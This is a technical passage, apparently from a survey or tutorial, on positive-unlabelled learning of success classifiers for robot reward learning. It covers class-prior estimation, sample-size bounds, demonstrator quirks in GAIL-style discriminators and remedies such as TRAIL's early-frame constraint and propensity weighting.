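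CVIR has its own weakness when successes and failures share many frames. In the original three-state world it happens to work perfectly. The top quarter of the unlabelled frames contains all of A (15%) and some of B (10%), and the rest is half B and half C, exactly like the failures. But if failed episodes spend 10% of their time in A, 40% in B and 50% in C, the true probability of success for A drops to 0.67. CVIR still discards every unlabelled A frame, so nothing pulls A's score below 1, whereas the PU loss with unlimited data would give 0.67. Successful and failed robot episodes often share frames, since a failed attempt at stacking can look like a good one until the block slips. Garg and colleagues justify CVIR mainly for classes that do not overlap, a condition that fits photographs of dogs and cats better than single frames from a robot's camera.

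### When labelled failures would be better

Someone with a robot log could also watch some of the unlabelled episodes and label the failures. Let n_P, n_U and n_N be the numbers of demonstrations, unlabelled episodes and labelled failures. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) derives limits on the error of both approaches. As Kiryo and colleagues summarise the result, the limit for PU learning is lower when

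η/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − η)/√n_N

The left side reflects the noise in estimating the failure term from demonstrations and unlabelled data, and the right side reflects the noise in measuring it on labelled failures.

For the invented log, the left side is 0.25/√40 + 1/√960 = 0.072. The limit is lower for PU learning as long as there are fewer than about 109 labelled failures. Three quarters of the unlabelled episodes failed, so finding 109 failures means watching about 145 episodes. In the rigid-object log of Cabi and colleagues, an episode lasts about 18 seconds on average, so watching 145 would take about 45 minutes. That is a modest amount of work for a single task, and the viewer would also find about 36 extra successes. The case for PU learning is stronger when a laboratory wants classifiers for dozens of tasks, or when a person can't judge the outcome quickly from the video.

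More unlabelled data can raise the threshold in the example from 109 labelled failures to at most 360, and only more demonstrations can raise it further. The insertion task of Żołna and colleagues has 189 demonstrations and 7,811 unlabelled episodes. Its threshold is about 650 if a quarter of the unlabelled episodes succeeded, and about 285 if 36% did, which is the share implied by the number of demonstrations.

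The condition compares two upper limits on error, so it can favour the method that does worse in practice. It also assumes a model of restricted flexibility. The MNIST experiment satisfied it comfortably, with 0.054 on the left and 0.071 on the right, but the unbiased PU network still did worse than the network with 50 labelled negatives. In the four later benchmarks, the non-negative loss beat ordinary training on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. But Kiryo and colleagues had chosen the number of labelled negatives with this condition in mind. For MNIST they used about 270, a quarter of the threshold for unlimited unlabelled data. These results show that PU learning can beat ordinary training when there are few labelled failures, but they provide little evidence about how the two compare when there are many.

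The limits are too loose to predict a classifier's accuracy at this scale. For the invented log at 95% confidence, the 2016 limit allows an excess error of 0.33, even without its term for the model's flexibility. By comparison, a classifier that always predicts "failure" has an error rate of only 0.25.

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, analyse how much data is needed for classifiers with VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. With random labelling and a known α, getting within ε of the best available classifier's error takes on the order of d/ε² positives and d/ε² unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The upper bound was already known, and they proved a matching lower bound for α = 0.5. Halving the excess error therefore takes about four times as many of both,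 and a huge unlabelled log cannot make up for having only a handful of demonstrations. For a neural network, d is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so the result describes how error falls with more data but doesn't give a robot laboratory a usable target.

If some available classifier makes no mistakes, the requirement falls to about d/ε. Mansouri and Ben-David also allow biased labelling in this case. If some kinds of success appear in the demonstrations only r times as often as they do among successes in general, the number of positives needed grows by a factor of 1/r. If a kind of success never appears in the demonstrations, r is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds.

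When α is unknown and no perfect classifier is available, no method can guarantee an error below max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) times that of the best classifier, however much data there is. At α = 0.25 this factor is 3, so if the best classifier has an error of 5%, no method can guarantee an error below 15%. Mansouri and Ben-David give a method that comes arbitrarily close to this factor. For a loss that counts mistakes, their method amounts to setting η to 0.5, the value that Żołna and colleagues used.

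All of these results assume that the examples within each set are independent. Frames of one episode are far from independent, because they show the same objects in the same light, often a fraction of a second apart. At 400 frames per episode, the 189 insertion demonstrations contain 75,600 frames. Counting frames instead of episodes multiplies n_P, n_U and n_N by 400, which leaves the comparison between PU learning and labelled failures unchanged but makes the sampling error look 20 times smaller. If the losses on any two frames of an episode have a correlation of 0.5, its 400 frames carry about as much information as two independent ones. The number of episodes is therefore the safer sample size. A test set also needs whole episodes that the classifier has never seen, because a held-out frame from a training episode is nearly a copy of the training frames next to it.

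## Classifiers that learn the demonstrator instead of the task

The PU loss uses the demonstrations to estimate how much the successes among the unlabelled episodes contribute to the loss. This requires the demonstrations to look like those successes, but in real laboratories they often don't. A demonstrator quirk is a feature that marks who or what produced the demonstrations but has no bearing on success, such as the lighting on the day of recording. A classifier that relies on a quirk can separate demonstrations from unlabelled episodes almost perfectly and still be worthless as a reward.

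### Where quirks come from

If someone records all 40 demonstrations of the invented log in one afternoon, the demonstrations share the same daylight, camera angle and clutter on the table. The starting pose can also be a quirk of the demonstrations if the person returns the arm to a home position before each attempt, while the policies start from wherever the last episode ended.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, simulated the kind of change in appearance that scratches and wear cause on a real robot arm. They made the gripper light in one of the two data sources and dark in the other. A version of GAIL then did worse at learning to lift a block, even though the researchers were already randomly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images.

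People also work at their own pace, and Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, point out that a person may pause to think before acting. They used human recordings of a simulated hand opening a door and hammering a nail. The demonstrators chose when to stop, so the recordings varied in length, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Showing the discriminator actions as well as observations usually helped when a trained policy supplied the demonstrations, but it did harm with the human recordings. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in length forced the learner to repeat the movement at a different speed.

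A classifier can also learn accidental details of a small sample. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues collected 100 human demonstrations of lifting a block while two other blocks lay on the table. The other blocks' positions had nothing to do with success, but the discriminator memorised all 100 starting layouts. To confirm this, the researchers started the learner's training episodes from layouts taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use the layout to tell the two apart. The learner did much better in tests, which still used random layouts. This is strong evidence that the layouts caused the failure, because nothing else had changed.

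### What a quirk does to the PU loss

Let p_L(s) be how often frame s occurs in the demonstrations and p_H(s) how often it occurs in the hidden successes. Random labelling means that p_L = p_H. Without it, and with η = α, the ideal output of the PU classifier is

D(s) = αp_L(s)/p_U(s) = P(success | s) × p_L(s)/p_H(s)

This is the true probability of success multiplied by the frame's over-representation in the demonstrations.

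Suppose a desk lamp is on in all 40 demonstrations but in only a tenth of the unlabelled episodes, whether they succeed or fail. Suppose also that the classifier's input is only the last frame of each episode, which shows either a stack or no stack. A stack under the lamp is ten times as common in the demonstrations as among the hidden successes, so its score rises to the maximum of 1. A stack without the lamp never occurs in the demonstrations and scores 0. The classifier therefore rejects 216 of the 240 hidden successes, even with unlimited data and the correct class prior. The ideal naive classifier also gives these 216 a score of 0, and correcting its scores afterwards doesn't help.

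The problem gets worse if the lamp is never on in the unlabelled data. Suppose also that a green block lies on the left of the tray in every demonstration and, by chance, in a quarter of the unlabelled episodes. The table compares three classifiers, each giving 1 to frames with one feature and 0 to all others. The comparison uses η = 0.25 and the sigmoid loss, with a penalty of 1 − D for a success and D for a failure.

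| Feature that gets a score of 1 | Failure term | Unbiased PU loss | Non-negative PU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green block on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp on | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The unbiased loss is lowest for the lamp detector, and the non-negative loss is the same for all three. The corrective step in non-negative training pushes the network away from the lamp detector by raising the scores of unlabelled frames, but the loss doesn't determine which frames' scores rise. A classifier that scores frames with the lamp 1 and all other frames 0.25 also has a failure term of 0 and a loss of 0, and it gives every unlabelled episode the same reward.

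Which of these solutions training finds depends on the network's inductive bias. In the preprint of their paper, Xu and Denil ask whether it is possible to design networks with a bias better suited to PU reward learning. The conference version leaves this passage out.

A classifier produces flat labels when it relies on a quirk that perfectly identifies the demonstrator. Żołna and colleagues tested a learner with such labels. In plain block lifting, it reached about half the reward that their own method did. With the two distractor blocks on the table, it scored less than 5 out of a possible 200.

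### Xu and Denil's imitation experiments

Although the loss offers no guarantee against quirks, Xu and Denil found that it helped in practice. They tested it on three simulated tasks. In the walker task, a two-legged figure must walk forward. In lifting, a Kinova Jaco arm must pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray that also holds three coloured cubes. In stacking, the arm must put the red cube on the blue one. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received numerical measurements from the simulator, which made policy learning easier and let the experiment focus on the reward.

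A policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. Xu and Denil ran each of four methods five times:

- GAIL in its original form
- GAIL with heavy image augmentation and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- the same regularised GAIL with the unbiased PU loss
- the same regularised GAIL with the non-negative PU loss

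All four came close to the demonstrator on the walker task. In lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and never learned the task, while the non-negative version learned much faster than regularised GAIL and nearly matched the demonstrator. In stacking, regularised GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The non-negative version did not master stacking either, but its best performance was far higher than regularised GAIL's.

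Part of the gap may come from tuning, because Xu and Denil searched for a good η for each task and ordinary GAIL has no such setting. The demonstrator and the learner also worked in the same simulated scene, with the same light, cameras and gripper. The experiment therefore tests whether the classifier avoids relying on memorised layouts and, to some extent, on the demonstrator's way of moving. It does not test whether the classifier can handle changes in lighting or camera position.

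To see what the discriminators had learned, Xu and Denil tracked how often each one classified frames as successes while a policy learned to lift. They used four sets of frames and fixed η at 0.5 for the PU version.

| Frames | Ordinary discriminator | Non-negative PU discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations used in training | Success throughout | 100% success |
| Held-out demonstrations | Falls as the policy learns | 100% success |
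| Known failures | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| The policy's own episodes | — | Rises as the policy improves, to about η |

The falling score on held-out demonstrations shows that the ordinary discriminator had memorised individual recordings. Żołna and colleagues had seen the same thing with human demonstrators. Their ordinary discriminator scored the demonstrations it was trained on close to 1, but scored 25 new ones below 0.5.

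The PU version's 100% is good evidence against this kind of memorising, but the classifier could still have learned to recognise a quirk of the demonstrator. Such a classifier would also give the held-out demonstrations 100%, because they came from the same demonstrator. It would give the known failures 0% if something other than the demonstrator had produced them.

The rising score on the policy's own episodes is more informative, because these include successes by the policy rather than the demonstrator. But the non-negative loss pushes the unlabelled scores up to roughly the assumed share of successes anyway. A more decisive test would use known successes by other policies, which none of the four sets provides.

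The percentages also can't be exact. They count frames, and the first frames of a demonstration show an untouched banana, just like the first frames of a failure. A classifier that scored all of these opening frames above 0.5 in demonstrations and below 0.5 in failures would have to be using something other than the task. More likely, the opening frames hardly affect the total, because an episode has 400 frames and a skilled policy picks up the banana early.

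### The test with changed distractors

Xu and Denil also tested a deliberate mismatch in the lifting task. They recorded the demonstrations with 5 cm cubes as distractors but trained the policy with 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks. A person could easily overlook the difference, but the discriminator can use it to separate demonstrations from unlabelled episodes perfectly, since every demonstration has cubes and no unlabelled episode does.

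The non-negative PU version still did better than ordinary GAIL. The loss can't guarantee this result, so the network's inductive bias must have helped. With η at 0.5, a discriminator that looked only at the distractors would violate the limit on the failure term and would have to give some of the policy's frames high scores too. A banana in the air is a conspicuous feature that demonstrations and policy frames can share. A brighter room or a different camera angle changes the whole image and might be easier to learn than the task.

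The method that stayed near optimal in this test learned a reward from recordings annotated with the true reward, and used a PU classifier only to discard unreliable predictions. For the separate imitation method, Xu and Denil report only that it beat its ordinary counterpart.

Xu and Denil also became more cautious in describing their results. In the preprint, they wrote that treating the policy's episodes as unlabelled "largely eliminates the overfitting problem in GAIL". In the conference version, they wrote that it "does not entirely eliminate overfitting", since performance on the manipulation tasks eventually declines. They suggest that the constantly changing data and the fixed η may be responsible. Training on a fixed log would avoid the changing data, but the demonstrator's quirks would remain.

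In the broadest independent test, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task, and compared the PU loss with other ways of regularising a discriminator. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, did best overall. When each method had its best settings, the PU loss beat spectral normalisation only on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Regularisation in general also helped more on those two tasks, which Orsini and colleagues take as a sign that a discriminator overfits more easily to human idiosyncrasies than to those of a trained policy.

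This fits the idea that PU learning helps most when the demonstrator is unusual, but two tasks are too few to establish it. The PU loss was also harder to tune. It worked best with a discriminator learning rate of one millionth, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. The tasks used numerical states instead of camera images, so lighting and viewpoint had no effect.

### Augmentation, weaker classifiers and split data

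Image augmentation randomly changes every training image in both sets. If it changes brightness by more than the difference between the demonstrator's afternoon and the rest of the log, brightness is of little use for telling the sets apart. Xu and Denil changed contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 2, shifted the hue slightly, cropped the images to 80%, flipped some left to right and added noise. In their 2019 experiments, Żołna and colleagues also rotated images, and hid some inputs when several cameras or sensors were available.

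Augmentation covers only the differences that somebody anticipated. None of these augmentations moves a distractor block relative to the others or swaps a dark gripper for a light one. Some can also damage the signal, as flipping images would if the task were to put the block in the left-hand box.

Spectral normalisation, dropout and smaller networks all reduce a classifier's capacity to memorise, but Żołna and colleagues argue that they can't solve the problem in general. To reward lifting the red block, a classifier must be able to find it in the image, and a network that can do that can also find the blue and green blocks. A quirk of the demonstrations may also be simpler than the task. Detecting that a lamp is on takes very little capacity, so strong regularisation could stop the classifier from learning the task but not from detecting the lamp.

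Their experiments partly support this. Spectral normalisation helped GAIL a little, but GAIL still failed when there were distractors. A small classifier on top of a random, untrained image network did better. With one further change it beat behaviour cloning, but not the constraint described below. Random features make positions harder to memorise, but not impossible.

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) proposes a regulariser for a discriminator that separates expert data from supplementary data of unknown quality. The method estimates how likely each observation and action is under each source, and trains the discriminator towards the ratio of these likelihoods as well as the usual labels. This makes training more stable when expert data are scarce. But the ratio describes the source of the data, not success, so if the expert has quirks,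 a more accurate estimate of the ratio reproduces them more faithfully.

Splitting the data limits the problem of memorised unlabelled episodes. In the 2020 offline study by Żołna and colleagues, the reward model trained on only half of these episodes, so it could not memorise a label of 0 for successes in the other half. The protection is incomplete because the model also scores the half it was trained on and all the demonstrations. Training a second model on the other half, and having each model score only the episodes it has not seen, would fix this for the unlabelled data. Neither version stops a model from relying on a consistent but irrelevant difference between the demonstrations and the unlabelled data. If the lamp is off in both halves, a model that relies on it will reject the successes in both.

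### Forbidding the use of the first ten frames

The method of Żołna and colleagues, called TRAIL after their paper's title, uses the fact that nothing relevant to the task has happened at the start of an episode. The first ten frames cover half a second on one of their simulated arms and a second on the other. They show the light, the gripper and the distractors, but no lifted block. If a classifier can tell from these frames whether an episode is a demonstration, it must be using something irrelevant. Each training step for the discriminator goes as follows:

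1. Compute the ordinary GAIL objective G on frames from the demonstrations and from the policy's episodes. G is the sum of log D over the demonstration frames and log(1 − D) over the policy's frames, and training maximises it.
2. Take equal numbers of early frames from both sources and measure how many the discriminator assigns to the correct one.
3. If it gets at least half of them right, subtract the same objective for the early frames. Otherwise leave the early frames out.

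In one line, training maximises

G(all frames) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ ½] · G(early frames)

The subtraction trains the discriminator to ignore whatever separates the early frames, so nobody has to list the quirks in advance. Of the three classifiers in the table above, the constraint penalises the lamp and green-block detectors, because the lamp and the block are visible from the start. It does not penalise the stack detector, because no early frame contains a stack.

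TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on four tasks with 100 human demonstrations each, while plain GAIL failed on all of them. It also worked with the changed gripper and gave similar scores to the 25 new demonstrations and the ones used in training. On the two tasks where the researchers varied the number of frames, anything from 1 to 20 worked, and performance declined gradually beyond that.

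The constraint does not replace augmentation. The next table shows the best reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. The version of GAIL in this comparison ends the policy's episodes once they appear to be succeeding, so that fewer successes count as failures.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL, episodes cut off | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
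| Lifting with distractors | GAIL, episodes cut off | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with distractors | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Only the combination worked when distractors were on the table. A plausible reason is that the discriminator can satisfy the constraint by memorising the early frames separately, and augmentation makes that harder.

The method misses quirks that appear after the first half second, such as a teleoperator's pauses, the path of the arm and the way a person closes the gripper. The constraint is also unsuitable if some unlabelled episodes begin with the block already in the gripper or on top of the other one, because their early frames then contain information about the task. For such cases, Żołna and colleagues suggest running a random policy in both settings and using those recordings for the constraint. This worked about as well in their test, but it requires access to the demonstrator's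 original set-up.

For their offline study, Żołna and colleagues adapted the constraint to a fixed log. They subtract the early-frame loss whenever the first ten frames of the demonstrations score higher on average than those of the unlabelled episodes. They compared this with the PU loss on the same tasks. For two of them, the average returns over three runs, out of a possible 400, were:

| Task | Augmentation and splitting only | With PU loss | With early-frame constraint | True rewards |
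|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 173 | 214 | 224 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 232 | 257 | 178 | 300 |

On the sliding task, the difference between the PU loss and the constraint was smaller than the spread between runs. On the banana task, the constraint did worse than using neither. But the researchers had picked the demonstrations at random from the successes, so these logs contained no lasting quirks for the constraint to remove. The comparison shows how well the two methods cope with memorisation and mislabelled successes, but gives little evidence about a log in which a person made all the demonstrations. The study also tests the methods separately, though it would be natural to combine them, since the PU loss corrects for hidden successes and the constraint removes cues to the source.

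### Modelling which successes get labels

Statisticians take a more direct approach and estimate how the labelling works. Bekker and Davis define the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a success with features x is labelled. If labelling is random, e is the same for every success. Under a weaker assumption they call "selected at random", e may vary, but only with x.

The loss is simple to correct if e is known. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, weight each labelled success by its propensity. A labelled success that had a one-in-seven chance of being labelled stands for seven successes, six of them unlabelled. The corrected loss therefore counts it seven times as a success and subtracts its loss as a failure six times, to cancel the six unlabelled successes that were counted as failures.

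In the earlier log, where the lamp is on in a tenth of the unlabelled episodes, 40 of the 64 successes under the lamp are labelled. The propensity e is therefore 0.625 for these successes, and each demonstration stands for 1.6 of them. The weighted demonstrations account for all 64 but for none of the 216 successes without the lamp, which have a propensity of 0 and so no labelled example to weight. The correction works when some kinds of success are rare among the demonstrations, but not when they are missing.

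In practice e is unknown too. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) assumes that labelling depends on only some of the attributes, and estimates e by alternating between guessing the hidden labels and refitting the model. For a robot log, somebody would have to name those attributes, such as the operator or the time of day. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) fits the classifier and the propensity score together. On 20 data sets, this method matched or beat earlier methods that estimate propensities. Without further assumptions, however, we can't tell from a robot log whether a kind of episode is rarely labelled because it rarely succeeds or because people rarely demonstrate it.

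### Misleading cues in recent reward models

Reward models trained on far larger collections of video also respond to irrelevant features. When *MARVL* (2026) switched the camera every five steps during a single successful episode, the raw reward from a vision-language model fluctuated wildly. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same fault in Robometer, a pretrained robot reward model, by giving it information about the camera's geometry. On a cube-picking task with a changed field of view, this reduced the error in estimated progress by about 21% compared with fine-tuning on images alone. The method requires camera positions, which old logs may not record.

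Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, try to separate the task from its surroundings inside the model. They first train an encoder that receives the written instruction along with the video, so it mainly needs to store what the instruction leaves out, such as the background. They then freeze that encoder and withhold the instruction from the part that reconstructs the video, so a second encoder has to recover the missing information from the images. The reward at each step is the change in how well this second encoding fits the predictions of another model, which also receives the instruction and the preceding frames.

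Policies trained with this reward succeeded in 94.3% of attempts on 12 simulated tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best competing learned reward. All the policies also received the benchmark's own reward, and the new model's training data included several large robot datasets that the competing models' data did not, so the gain can't be attributed to the separation alone.

Some misleading cues have nothing to do with the demonstrator. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a robot to open the middle one of several drawers and scored its attempts with Robometer. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. A drawer usually opens when the robot succeeds, so a model can learn to treat any opening drawer as success, regardless of the instruction. The early-frame constraint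 would not catch this, because no drawer moves in the first ten frames.

### Recording data that separates the quirk from success

If two features always occur together, a classifier cannot learn which one matters from more of the same recordings. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small example. A robot was supposed to learn a feature tied to a laptop, but a cup stood near it. When people corrected only the robot's movements, none of the models learned that the laptop was the relevant object. After people moved the laptop away from the cup, one model did. The equivalent for a stacking classifier is to record some demonstrations with the lamp off, the camera shifted and different objects on the table.

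Using several demonstrators helps for the same reason. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a penalty on features whose link with the label changes between groups of demonstrations. The penalty requires varied demonstrations from several settings, and it would still miss a trait that all the demonstrators share.

Failed human attempts may be the easiest source of such data, since someone has to sort them out of the demonstrations anyway. At the 15% failure rate of the DeepMind log, a person who records 40 successes also records about seven failures, with the same lighting and pace. Adding these to the loss as labelled failures would directly penalise a classifier that detects the lamp, because the lamp is on in the failures too. Xu and Denil give a formula for combining labelled failures with demonstrations and unlabelled data, but leave testing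 it to future work.

Labelled failures don't remove every misleading cue, though. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to take a book from a shelf. In its training data, one way of pulling out the book occurred mostly against a white background. As a result, a white background often led the robot to use that method even when another book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. Classifiers trained on the robot's failed and successful attempts appeared to predict failure from the stacked book instead of the background. The background had been white in every test, so it could not distinguish the failures from the successes.

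## How many unlabelled episodes are successes

Training with the PU loss requires a value for α, as does correcting naive scores after training. Methods exist for estimating α from the demonstrations and unlabelled episodes, but much work on PU learning leaves this step to the user. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026), which trains a model to rank examples, treats α as known and refers readers who don't know it to estimators published between 2015 and 2021. All such estimators require an assumption about the failures, because the data alone do not determine α.

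### Why the data do not determine α

In the three-state world, someone with unlimited data would know how often states A, B and C occur in the demonstrations (0.60, 0.40 and 0) and in the unlabelled episodes (0.150, 0.475 and 0.375). The true α is 0.25, but the same frequencies in the unlabelled episodes would arise if only 10% of those episodes succeeded and the failed ones spent 10% of their time in A, 48.3% in B and 41.7% in C. For state A, for instance, 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.150.

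The same trick works for any value α′ below α. It moves some of the successes into the failure distribution, which becomes

p_N′ = [(α − α′)p_P + (1 − α)p_N] / (1 − α′)

Garg and colleagues give this construction to show that nobody can tell the two descriptions apart without seeing labelled failures.

The data do set an upper limit. If 30% of the episodes had succeeded, the successes alone would put 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 of all frames in A, but only 0.15 of the frames are there. Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, prove that the values compatible with the data are exactly those above 0 and up to

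α* = the smallest value of p_U(s)/p_P(s)

where s ranges over the observations that occur in successes. The ratio is 0.25 for A and 1.19 for B, so α* is 0.25.

Most estimators aim at α*, which equals α when the failure distribution is not itself a mixture that contains some of the success distribution. Garg and colleagues credit this condition, called irreducibility, to a 2010 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. For a robot, it roughly means that some observations occur only in successes. A red block resting on a blue one, with the gripper open and well clear, is a good candidate, but a red block held just above the blue one can also occur in failures, because the robot may still drop it. The condition is harder to meet when the camera can't see the outcome. For example, a plug fully in its socket may look the same as one a millimetre short.

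When the condition fails, α* is too high. Suppose again that failed episodes spend 10% of their time in A, 40% in B and 50% in C. The ratio for A is then 0.225/0.60 = 0.375, but α is still 0.25. Putting 0.375 into the PU loss would give A a score of 1, although its true probability of success is 0.67. Setting η to α* always gives the most success-like observation a score of 1, whether or not it guarantees success. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin and Long, 2018) therefore treats the scores obtained this way as upper bounds on the probabilities.

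Irreducibility also doesn't guarantee that success-only observations are common. If they are extremely rare, an estimator may need an enormous log to find them, and Garg and colleagues note that in the worst case the estimate converges arbitrarily slowly.

### Best-bin estimation

When no image occurs twice, p_U and p_P cannot be compared image by image. Lin and Long prove that replacing each observation with its score from the ideal naive classifier leaves α* unchanged. Intuitively, this score rises with p_P/p_U, so the observations with the highest scores are those where p_U/p_P is smallest. The problem then involves one number per observation instead of thousands of pixels.

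Real classifiers are not ideal, and the best-bin estimation of Garg and colleagues asks less of them. It requires only that the classifier's top scores go to a reasonable number of successes and almost no failures. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a naive classifier on some of the demonstrations and unlabelled episodes, and hold out the rest.
2. Score the held-out data.
3. For each threshold c, find the share of demonstrations that score at least c, written q_P(c), and the same share of unlabelled episodes, q_U(c).
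4. Choose the threshold where q_U(c)/q_P(c) is reliably small, and take the ratio there as the estimate.

Suppose a classifier trained on other data scores the whole invented log, and 30 of the 40 demonstrations and 180 of the 960 unlabelled episodes pass some threshold. If no failures pass, all 180 are successes. Three quarters of the demonstrations pass, so the 180 should be about three quarters of the hidden successes, which gives a total of about 240. This is a quarter of the unlabelled episodes, the same as the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.1875/0.75 = 0.25.

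Failures that pass push the estimate up. With q_N(c) for their pass rate, the ratio is

q_U(c)/q_P(c) = α + (1 − α) · q_N(c)/q_P(c)

If 18 of the 720 failures also passed, the estimate would be 0.275. Raising the threshold removes such failures but leaves fewer episodes to count. If 12 hidden successes pass a threshold, about 2 demonstrations should pass it too. If 4 demonstrations happen to pass instead, the ratio is 0.125, half the true value. Simply taking the smallest ratio would favour these chance underestimates.

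Garg and colleagues therefore minimise the ratio plus an allowance for sampling error, which is larger when fewer demonstrations pass the threshold. At a 90% confidence level, the total is about 0.60 for the threshold that 30 demonstrations pass and 2.7 for the one that 4 pass. The threshold with the lower total is used, and the reported estimate is its ratio without the allowance, 0.25.

They also derive a bound on the error of the ratio. With n_P held-out demonstrations and n_U held-out unlabelled episodes, the error exceeds the following amount with probability at most δ:

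(1/q_P) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2n_U)) + (q_U/q_P) · √(log(4/δ)/(2n_P))]

In the example, with δ = 0.1, the bound is (0.044 + 0.25 × 0.215)/0.75 = 0.13, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.38. The bound is cautious because it covers every threshold at once. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the usual approximation for proportions gives a margin of about 0.05.

However, the example used the whole log for estimation and left nothing for training. With half of the episodes held out and the same pass rates, the bound rises to 0.18. With a fifth held out, the proportion that Garg and colleagues used, it rises to 0.29, which is larger than the estimate. A laboratory with 40 demonstrations can use this method to learn whether successes are rare or common, but not much more.

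### How well the estimators do on benchmarks

Garg and colleagues tested best-bin estimation on images and film reviews, with positives making up half of the unlabelled data. They also tested a combined method, (TED)ⁿ, which alternates between estimating α and training. Before each pass through the data, it makes a new best-bin estimate on held-out examples and discards that share of the unlabelled examples, starting with those most likely to be positive, as CVIR does. It begins with naive training because early estimates are often close to 1, and using them would mean discarding nearly everything.

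The table gives the absolute error in the estimated share. An asterisk marks methods that used a classifier whose training was stopped at the best point, which the researchers identified using full labels.

| Task and network | (TED)ⁿ | Best-bin* | Elkan and Noto* | Kernel | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in two halves, ResNet | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
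| Digits 0–4 and 5–9, fully connected | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Digits 1 and 7, fully connected | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Digits 0–7 and 3–9, fully connected | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.120 | – | – |

Elkan and Noto's estimator uses the average score of held-out positives to estimate the probability that a positive is labelled. This estimate is correct only if positives and negatives never look alike. In the three-state world, where both positives and negatives visit B, the estimator would give α = 0.38 even with unlimited data.

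The kernel estimator maps the examples into a space where it can measure the distance between the two distributions. The decision-tree estimator, by Bekker and Davis, divides the input space to look for a region that contains almost only positives. Neither uses the neural network, and both received each image compressed to 50 numbers. They do well on digits, where that compression loses little, but badly on photographs, which are more like a robot's camera images.

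The row with digits 0–7 and 3–9 is the closest to a robot log in one respect, because its two classes share the digits 3 to 7, much as successful and failed episodes share frames, but 0, 1 and 2 occur only among the positives. Best-bin estimation was off by 0.10 on this row, three times its error on the digits that don't overlap.

The estimates also depend on the classifier. With a fully connected network that classified CIFAR-10 images poorly, best-bin estimation was off by 0.18 and (TED)ⁿ by 0.23. The other methods that use a naive classifier got worse as it memorised more of the unlabelled positives, but (TED)ⁿ did not, so it is the more practical choice for a robot log. Its final classifiers were trained without the true α, but their accuracy was within three percentage points of that of CVIR, which was given the true α, on all eight image and text tests, and higher on four.

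These data sets are much larger than a set of 40 demonstrations. The smallest test, on measurements of concrete, had 162 positive training examples. The error there was 0.07 for (TED)ⁿ and 0.15 for best-bin estimation.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly changes the assumptions. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) assumes that each feature contributes its own smooth curve to the ratio between the positive and negative distributions. This makes the share of successes identifiable without requiring observations that occur only in successes. The assumption suits measurements such as joint angles and gripper force better than raw pixels.

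*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) uses two unlabelled sets with different shares of positives and estimates both shares. Robot logs often contain such sets, for example episodes from an early policy and from a later one. The method would require successes to look alike across the two policies, and failures to do so too, which is doubtful if the later policy fails in new ways.

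*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) discusses an upward bias in estimators that fit a scaled copy of the positive distribution to the unlabelled one. Negatives that resemble positives make the copy too large. The paper describes a remedy from earlier work by du Plessis and colleagues, which rules out any copy that rises above the unlabelled distribution and so again limits the scale to at most α*.

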